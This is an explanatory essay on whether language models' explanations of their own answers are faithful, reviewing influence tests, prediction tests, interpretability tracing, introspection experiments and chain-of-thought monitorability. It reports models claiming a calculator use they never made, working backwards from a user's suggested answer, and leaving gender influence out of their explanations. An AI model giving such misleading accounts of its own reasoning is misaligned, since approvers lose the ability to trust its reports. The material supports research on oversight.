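The score also depends on how many of the changes alter the decision. If only 10 of the 200 had done so, and the model had still mentioned 40% of those and 10% of the rest, the correlation would be about 0.2. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if similar shares of the changes altered their decisions.

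A more basic weakness is that the tester can discover only the influence of factors that somebody thought to change. Having a language model list the concepts in a question helps, but the list omits influences that aren't in the question, such as a general preference for the first option learned in training. A good score is therefore evidence about the factors tested, but little evidence about others.

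### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model calls 8,633 composite and explains, "I tried small divisors." An observer who accepts this will expect the model to call 7,917 composite, because 3 divides it, and 8,933 prime, because no small number divides it. If the model then calls 7,917 prime, the explanation has misled the observer.

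*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, applies this test to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the model will answer the similar one.
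3. The predictor makes a second prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The model answers the similar question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

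normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictor gains 9 of a possible 30 points, and the normalized gain is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same figure. A score of 100% means the explanations make the model perfectly predictable, and a negative score means they lower the predictor's accuracy.

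If the similar questions are too different from the original, the predictor has to guess what the model knows. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. That doesn't help much in predicting whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, since the predictor doesn't know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Questions that a language model makes up can also be unrealistic, for example by combining symptoms that don't occur together in real patients.

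Mayne and colleagues therefore took both questions from existing datasets. In one dataset, the model is given a short description of a patient, including age, type of chest pain and cholesterol, and classifies the patient as having heart disease or not. The similar question describes another patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and five predictor models.

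Explanations helped the predictors with all 18 models. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. These figures are averages, and the gain differed widely between subjects, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some models had no measurable gain on some datasets.

#### A model's own explanation against a stranger's

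Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help the predictor, whoever wrote it, so a gain of this size doesn't show that an explanation draws on information about how the model reached its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question.

The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, meaning they can use information about their own decisions that an outside observer doesn't have. The advantage may come from the chain of thought, which the outside models didn't see. But Google's Gemma 3 models,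 which don't write one, also had an advantage, the smallest of the five. Alternatively, models may pick up general facts about their own behaviour during training and not examine the particular decision at all.

The advantage is small. By the published figures, explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did, so a predictor could have learned most of the same information from another model's explanation. The result is some evidence that models have more insight into their own answers than others do, but it gives an approver little reason to treat a model as an authority on itself.

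#### Explanations that mislead

Some explanations made prediction worse. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the model's next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6 to 9% for the leading commercial ones.

In one example, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Someone who had read the explanation would expect the model to continue again, but it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

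The wider data don't support the view that misleading explanations usually hide a bias, although this case, like the nursing example, can be read that way. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were most likely to mislead if the second person had a different education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

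The test gives only indirect evidence about the computation, and it has so far covered only decisions between two options. The researchers consider extending it to free text an open problem, so it can't yet be used to score an explanation of a code change or a legal memo. The scores are also averages, so a model with a normalized gain of 35% may still give a highly misleading explanation of the one decision an approver is reviewing.

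### Training models to pass these tests

Once a test gives a score, developers can train a model to score higher. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with influence and mention in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They changed the prompts of two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in two ways. Some changes inserted a random word, so that "Jordan stayed late at the office" might become "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". Others added somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

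The researchers first checked whether each change altered the model's decision. During training, the model got a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned a change that mattered or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the changes in the training data mattered, so a model that always or never mentioned the change would earn half the possible reward.

The table gives the correlation between influence and mention before and after training. The last column is for datasets that the models didn't see in training. On those datasets, all the correlations were close to zero before training.

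| Model | Kind of change | Before | After | After, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Training clearly worked on questions like those in the training data. The improvement carried over to new datasets for opinions, fully for Qwen and partly for Llama, but hardly at all for random words. Training on one of these two kinds of change also did little for the other. The only clear transfer between them was a rise to 0.18 for Llama, and the paper's text and results table give opposite directions for that transfer.

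In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a change would alter their decision. The models got better at this on familiar kinds of questions, but they still left the influential changes out of their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to need separate training.

There are two reasons to discount the scores somewhat. First, the influence labels come from the models as they were before training, so a trained model could earn a reward for naming a factor that no longer affects it. Second, the researchers detected mentions by matching words. In one of their examples, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the possible answers makes the model choose another. The trained model's explanation says that Remy wouldn't worry about being "organized in a tutorially fashion".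 The explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word, but a reader wouldn't learn that the word had changed the model's decision.

Hase and Potts instead trained models to write chains of thought that help predict their answers. For hints, the model first answers a question that contains a hint and writes its chain of thought. A second model reads this and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence openly. Hase and Potts then train it towards chains of thought that lead to correct predictions and away from those that don't. They don't train the model to resist the hint, so it may keep following the hint as long as it admits doing so.

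To score the result, they multiplied the share of influential hints that the second model detects by the share of harmless hints that it correctly dismisses, then took the square root. For the 200 changes above, if every mention counts as a detection, the score would be √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. Unlike the correlation, the score doesn't depend on how many of the hints matter. Training raised it by about 35 points out of 100. The method also worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters. The larger models weren't more faithful before training, but they improved more.

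On ordinary related questions without hints, the same kind of training raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. Its effect also did not carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one. A model that has learned to write "the professor's opinion influenced me" may therefore still not mention the professor's doubts when they lead it to reject an answer.

These results suggest that training can make explanations more faithful about the kinds of influence it covers, but that developers shouldn't assume much improvement for other kinds. Training on a test also makes the test less informative, because a high score may mean only that the model has learned what the test rewards. Testers therefore need to use kinds of change that the developer didn't use in training.

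### Looking inside the model

The tests so far can show that a factor had an influence, but not how the model used it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the steps taken by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

A model's individual numbers are hard to interpret because each plays a part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a second model that approximately reproduces the activity of the first but uses units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "divide by 5". For a given prompt, they graphed which features had strengthened which others on the way to the answer. Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing a group of features in that model and checking whether the output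 changed as the graph predicted.

They used this method on three chains of thought:

- **A real calculation.** One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, which is 8, and using the result. What it wrote about this step was faithful.
- **An invented one.** Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, only what looked like a guess.
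- **A backwards one.** The third problem required the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then writing 0.8 as though it had computed the cosine. (The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.)

In the backwards case, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" one at a time, and each time the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning in the cosine problem led to the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model still got 8, despite some second-guessing.

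That last check is another input-change test, which anyone could have run without seeing inside the model. It would have shown that the suggestion determined the result. The graph also showed how, through a division that appears nowhere in the text. Access to the internals mattered more in the invented case, where there was no suggestion to vary.

The three cases show that all of this can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of the computation. In the invented case, they can't rule out that the model did some calculation that the graph missed. They also chose somewhat artificial problems and had a good idea of what they would find. Testing an unfamiliar output without any initial suspicion would be much harder.

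A technique that takes less work answers the narrower question of whether a model's answer was settled before the model wrote its reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five small models just before the chain of thought began and looked for a direction in them that separated eventual "yes" answers from eventual "no" answers. They measured the separation as the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case would score higher along that direction than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task.

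The score was lower on logic puzzles, between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on these puzzles, which suggests that the models did more of their reasoning in the text. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, the models often switched to that answer and sometimes invented facts to support it, as when one wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

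A model that reaches an answer before writing its chain of thought can still change that answer in response to the chain of thought. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, most models rarely changed their answers. But when the researchers inserted a misleading chain of thought in a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

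An early answer also does not prove that the reasons written afterwards are unfaithful. The model may have used the same considerations internally and then reported them correctly, in which case the text describes the model's reasons even though the answer did not depend on the text. Mayne and colleagues expect this distinction to matter more as models become more capable, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

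### Do the tests suit models that explain themselves?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Their main target is tests that alter the input and compare the outputs:

- The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed decision may be due to chance.
- Removing a comma can change an answer, so a tester can't assume that two prompts are alike for the model because they look alike to a person.
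- A model may go on classifying a text as positive after the tester has removed every positive word, because it relies on what it already knows.
- Prompts written by a language model may contain patterns that the model under test exploits.

Repeating each version of the question, as Matton and colleagues did, is a straightforward remedy for the problem of chance. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so chance is a fair objection to conclusions drawn from a single pair of their answers, including the pedestrian example.

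Sensitivity to commas is harder to deal with. A tester can at least measure it by making changes that shouldn't matter and counting how often the decision changes anyway. If changing the punctuation alters as many decisions as changing the gender, the test hasn't shown an effect specific to gender. But if a comma made the difference, an explanation that gives only medical reasons also leaves out something the decision depended on. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes a decision to certain words and the decision stays the same when they are removed.

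The prediction test, published five months before the objection, avoids several of these difficulties. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave tests based on prediction out of their discussion. Both questions in the test come from real records, so they contain no unnatural edits. The test also compares two predictions of the same answer, one made with the explanation and one without. Random variation in the model's answers makes both predictions less accurate, so it can't by itself make the explanations look helpful.

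Randomness limits the score, since nobody can reliably predict a model whose answers vary from run to run. To estimate the limit, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions repeatedly. A perfect predictor would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

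The reply is weaker on sensitivity to form. If a trivial difference in wording changes the model's second answer, the predictor will be wrong however good the explanation was, which lowers the explanation's score. A moderate score is therefore hard to interpret, because the explanations could be omitting important reasons or the model's decisions could be following no stable reasons at all. An approver should be cautious in both cases, but a developer would need to fix different things in each.

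### Where leading models stand

There is little evidence on the most capable models. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluation for the faithfulness of reasoning. The prediction test has since provided one for simple decisions. On that test, explanations from the leading models of early 2026 were useful on average but sometimes badly misleading.

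Developers also ask the more practical question of whether someone reading the chain of thought could catch the model misbehaving, a property they call monitorability. It requires less than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit a great deal and still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

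Testers may be able to read less of future models' reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of an architecture called a looped Transformer. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. Without readable reasoning steps, testers would lose the chain of thought as evidence, but they could still change the input or predict the model's other answers, because these tests need only the answers and whatever explanation the model gives.

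## Why a sincere explanation can misdescribe the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got this answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but when the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found a different method.

Their graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 strengthening a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 strengthening a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

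The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

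The model's account of its addition is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying step, and the tens digit came from the estimate. Their graphs cover only part of the computation, so they could have missed one, though the paths they found are enough to produce the answer without carrying.

### A skill and a description learned separately

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) proposes that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain sums from text in which people describe carrying. It had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance, because training adjusted its parameters towards right answers without specifying a method. Nothing in this process compares the method with the description. The proposal is plausible, but the addition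 study doesn't test it. A direct test might be to train a model on text with no descriptions of carrying and see how it explains its sums.

The explanation seems sincere, since Lindsey and colleagues asked a short, neutral question and the model had no obvious reason to hide an estimate. It is reasonable to assume that the model would give the same account consistently, but they published only one exchange, so this remains an assumption.

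If the assumption holds, the explanation is sincere but unfaithful. It is also sufficient for checking by most approvers, who can repeat the addition themselves. Honesty training would not correct the explanation, because the model isn't withholding a more accurate one. The model would need better information about its own computation, or a way to put the information it has into words.

### People also misreport their reasons

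*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviewed evidence of the same problem in people. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all of them denied it.

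The shoppers were probably sincere. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often don't observe what caused it. Instead, they apply a general theory about why people choose stockings, and that theory doesn't include position. As evidence, they cited experiments in which people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as those who had been in it.

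A confabulation is a false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description well. An outsider would guess the same about someone who had just added 36 and 59, because most people explain such a sum that way.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their judgements accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people regard as a cause. They also accepted that people know much about their current feelings, plans and focus of attention that others don't. They mainly doubted people's reports of the processes that lead to a judgement. A model, too, might be able to report some of its internal states while being wrong about how it reached an answer.

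The comparison with people supports caution, but it doesn't establish what models can do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways that training pushes models towards confabulation. Training on human text teaches a model how people explain their reasoning, whether or not the model reasons that way. Rewards for helpful replies can then favour a convincing explanation over an admission that the model can't tell.

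### What introspection requires

An accurate self-report may not come from introspection. If Claude had replied, "I combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit," that would have been true. But a newer model might say the same because its training text included an article about the addition study, and it would give that reply even if it had used another method.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that exclude cases like this. The first is accuracy, which the carrying story fails. The second is grounding, which requires the report to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's example of a true but ungrounded report is a model calling itself a transformer, the usual type of language model, because it was trained to.

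The third criterion, internality, requires that this dependence run through the model's internal activity and not through text it has already written. A model may infer from its last few strange replies that somebody has manipulated it. The inference may be correct and useful, but anyone who read the same replies could have made it.

The fourth criterion is that the model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state before it reports that state. Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", and then ask what it is thinking about, it might answer "I am thinking about love" and produce the last word because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have represented anything about itself before writing "love".

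This shortcut is harder to take if the researchers instead ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because an urge to write "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". But a correct reply is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, and Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated such representations directly.

### Injecting a concept

To test for grounding, a researcher has to know what state the model is in and be able to change it. Lindsey does this by concept injection, which adds the activations for a known concept to a model's ongoing activity. It uses the same technique as steering a model towards honesty, but here the aim is to see whether the model notices. The main experiment has four steps:

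1. **Find the concept.** Lindsey gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a direction that roughly represents dust.
2. **Ask the question.** A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and may or may not do so. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
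3. **Inject the concept.** Lindsey adds the direction to the activations in one layer as the model reads the question and writes its reply. In control trials, nothing is added.
4. **Score the reply.** A second model counts a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because injection also makes the model more likely to write about dust. If the word "dust" appeared first, the model could infer the injection from its own text.

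Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the thought was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, neither reported an injected thought.

A positive reply in this experiment is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a tester injects a concept in half the trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, a correct detection would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%, while a failure to detect one would lower it only to about 45%.

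A weak injection often had no visible effect, while a very strong one could dominate the reply or turn it into nonsense. In other failures, the model reported no injected thought even though the concept affected its words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported detecting nothing and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations of the successes. The first was that injection makes a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, but it didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The second was that the model claimed a detection because doing so let it write about the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could write about any concept after answering "no", and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

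The results depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. In another version, the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept. An approver who asks "How did you reach this answer?" gives the model even less help, since the question doesn't direct it to any particular internal state.

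Even a successful reply may contain confabulation. A model that correctly named "dust" might add that the thought felt artificial or seemed to come from outside. The experimenters can confirm the detection and the name, but not the added description. Accurate and invented parts can appear in the same sentence, with nothing in the wording to show which is which.

#### Remembering an intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an approver's situation, because it concerns an output the model has already given. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, as if the model had written it. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had intended.

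The text of the conversation up to that point was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. It could do this because a language model's activations at one point in a conversation can draw on those at earlier points. Sarkar assumes that nothing from the earlier computation is available to the explanation, which is wrong in at least this case.

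However, the model had not chosen the word in either case. Its claim to have intended "bread" was based on a real internal state but was still false. A report that depends on a model's state can therefore be wrong about where an output came from.

### Detecting a change without knowing its cause

In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial was either normal or had an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel pointed out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were therefore true in exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would do just as well as one that could detect the alteration.

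To separate the two, they added trials in which they manipulated only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to write related to that concept. They call this the "gaslight" condition. The model's state may well be unusual after this prompt, but nobody has changed its activations directly.

The researchers ran the experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude, with very few false alarms in normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. By this measure, Llama appeared to introspect considerably better than Claude. But both models often reported an injected thought when the researchers had changed only the prompt.

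That answer is perhaps excusable when the only alternative is "nothing", so the researchers added a third answer for a manipulation of the text. Llama-3.1-70B then performed close to chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Google's Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Claude's pattern in the simpler version but failed the harder one. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention, so its result provides little evidence on this question.

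Singh and colleagues argue that success in the simpler experiment doesn't establish introspection, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain it. They do not conclude that these models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart. They couldn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's study, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' activations, so it is unknown how Claude would do with three answers.

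There is some reason to think it might do better. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the models read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the same words. They could often name the concept when asked about their thoughts, and could still copy out the sentence when asked for the text. All the models did this well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But that task didn't include a prompt designed to produce the same preoccupation as the injection, so it doesn't replace the missing test.

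Singh and colleagues also require that a system represent its own state as such, a condition similar to Lindsey's fourth. Their example of a system that fails this condition is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeds a threshold, which could still be very reliable. They argue that correct answers alone, even with three options, cannot show whether a model does more than follow such a rule, and that researchers will also need evidence from inside the model.

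This last condition matters for deciding whether a model is self-aware in a strong sense. It matters less to an approver, who could use a reliable alarm however it worked. Confusing a prompt with an injection is the more serious problem for explanations. An open-weight model that reports an injection after reading a manipulative prompt may be right that something pushed it towards a concept, but it is wrong about what did. An approver who asks for the reasons behind an answer is asking about that kind of cause.

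### Privileged access

A model without privileged access to its own states can only make an informed guess about them, and another model that read the same text could make the same guess.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how easily inference from text can be mistaken for introspection. Researchers had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly estimate its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A later study asked for either a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. It was judging the style of the text, and a different model that read the same text did equally well.

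Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input matched the models' accuracy. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the most common label.

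Aoki and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts in a test of control. They told four open-weight models to write a fixed sentence over and over and to maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from their activations, for example from how positively the activations appeared to represent the sentence. Since the text never changed, a model could raise the score only by changing its internal state.

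Over 50 rounds, the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. In the researchers' main illustration, measured positivity rose even when they rewarded negativity or gave random scores. This is evidence against reliable control in these models, but it is weaker evidence about reporting, since a model might be able to describe a state it can't change.

In their prediction test, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations. After reviewing positive and negative results, Barez and colleagues conclude that models can have privileged access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. An approver would have to know whether a particular claim about a computation falls within those conditions, and nobody can yet list them.

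### Training models to explain their own computations

If a model lacks only the words for its internal states, training might supply them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three kinds of explanation. They first obtained the correct answers by examining or altering the model from outside, and then trained models to produce those answers:

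- **What a feature represents.** If a direction in the activations responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the explanation should be something like "city names".
- **What an internal change would do.** The researchers take activations from a sentence about Rome and put them into the processing of "Paris is the capital of". The explanation should predict whether the model's answer changes, and to what.
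- **What part of the input matters.** A multiple-choice question ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explanation should predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

The researchers trained one copy of a model to explain another copy, which they left unchanged. The two started out identical, but after training the explainer was no longer exactly the same as the model it explained. The researchers compared this explainer with other models that had the same training.

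On the second task, Qwen3-8B gave a completely correct explanation of its own behaviour 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain the same Qwen model, did so 54.1% of the time. On the third task, Qwen's score for explaining itself rose from 8.9% to 83.4% with training, while Llama scored 58.1% for explaining Qwen. On both tasks, Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen's behaviour.

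The first task included more explainers, and its results are harder to interpret. The model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures below shows a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The second shows how well descriptions of complete activations predicted where in a text those activations would be strong, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation.

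| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (its own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size and family, did about as well as the model's own copy, while the much larger and more capable 70B model did worse. The advantage may therefore come from similar architecture and activations rather than from a model's access to itself, and Li and colleagues suggest that similarity is what matters. The 70B model's figures in the table come from a version that first learned to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Without that training, its scores were 63.9 and 12.6.

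The objection is convincing for this task. If a sibling can read a model's activations as well as the model's own copy can, calling the copy's access "privileged" is misleading. The objection applies less directly to the task with hints, where the explainer receives only text and has no activations to decode. But a copy has another advantage there, because it can work out how it would answer without the hint, and its answer will usually match the original's. Singh and colleagues accept that this self-simulation counts as privileged access, but not that it shows a model monitoring itself. Finding out how much of the advantage is specific to the model itself would require testing close siblings on the second and third tasks too.

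It may not matter to an approver whether a model or its sibling gives the explanation, as long as the explanation is accurate. Training also changed which internal states Llama-3.1-8B could put into words. It scored 40.1 for descriptions of its own features before training, even when the researchers counted the best of five attempts, and 76.2 afterwards. The activations already contained the information needed for the better descriptions, but the model had to learn to express it.

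The same could be true of the addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for "the sum is near 92", and training might teach the model to mention it. But a faithful explanation of 36 + 59 would describe several steps that lead to the answer, and none of the three tasks requires that. A model also might not use the new skill when it explains itself in the ordinary way. In the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, a similar skill did not carry over to the models' explanations.

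The training also depends on the quality of the answers it uses, which come from other interpretability methods that make their own errors. Li and colleagues recommend checking a trained model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Explanations that justify an answer

One could object that this asks too much of an explanation. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain why 36 + 59 is 95 wants a reason to accept the answer, not an account of the pupil's brain. A mathematician can publish a proof that doesn't resemble how they discovered the theorem. On this view, an explanation should justify the answer, and describing how to carry the 1 does that well, whereas a list of the features that were active in Claude would help hardly anyone.

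This is a good argument about what to ask for, but it doesn't make the model's claims about its computation accurate. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, and its reply described, in the past tense, steps it had supposedly taken. The reply "The answer is 95 because 6 + 9 = 15 and 30 + 50 + 15 = 95" would have justified the sum without any claim about the computation.

A justification also supports only the answer it comes with. Knowing the model's real method helps an approver choose which other sums to test before trusting the model with them. An approver who believes the model carries digits will expect errors from missed carries, but with the two paths, the weak point is the estimate. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model might give that answer even though it had found the last digit correctly.

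Some justifications are also wrong about the world. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and choose settings for training other models. In both tasks, the models gave coherent explanations of why each change should help. In the task where they could observe little of what determined the result, their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the other task, their explanations were correct 30 percentage points more often than their changes succeeded.

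These experiments cover only two subjects, and the uncertainty is large. The total difference is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The experiments also concern the causes of a program's performance, not the models' own computations. But they show that a good result doesn't establish that the reason given with it is correct. An approver who relies on a justification has to check its steps, even if the model's previous recommendations worked.

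Justification is most useful where a short argument can establish the answer. No such argument exists for many of the judgements people delegate to AI systems, such as which of two candidates would make the better nurse. The model can list each candidate's relevant qualities, and the approver may agree that they are relevant. But if the approver relies on the model to weigh those qualities, it matters what the model gave weight to. GPT-3.5 gave respectable reasons for choosing between the nurses, but those reasons did not reveal that gender had affected its choice.

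### What an approver can infer from a sincere self-report

If an approver knows that a self-report is sincere, they can rule out that the model is hiding a different account. The report may still be wrong about the model, and how likely that is depends on the kind of claim it makes.

"6 + 9 is 15" is a claim about arithmetic. If the model is sincere, the claim is as credible as the model is competent at arithmetic, and the approver can check it anyway. "I ran the program and it finished without errors" is about an action outside the model, and a log may show whether it is true. "I relied mainly on the cholesterol reading" is about the model's own computation. The evidence that models are accurate is weakest for this last kind of claim, and sincerity adds little to that evidence.

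The approver can still treat such a claim as a hypothesis and test it by changing the reading. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to suggest explanations to test and to decide quickly which outputs need a closer look. They also recommend rewording the question, since an account that changes with the wording is probably unreliable. A consistent account may be unreliable too, since Claude could describe carrying however the question is worded.

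A confident tone is little evidence that an explanation describes the computation correctly. Barez and colleagues warn that models can express high confidence in accounts of computations they have not learned to analyse. This is separate from confidence in the answer. A model may rightly express high confidence that the answer is 95, and equally high confidence that it carried the 1, even if it did not.

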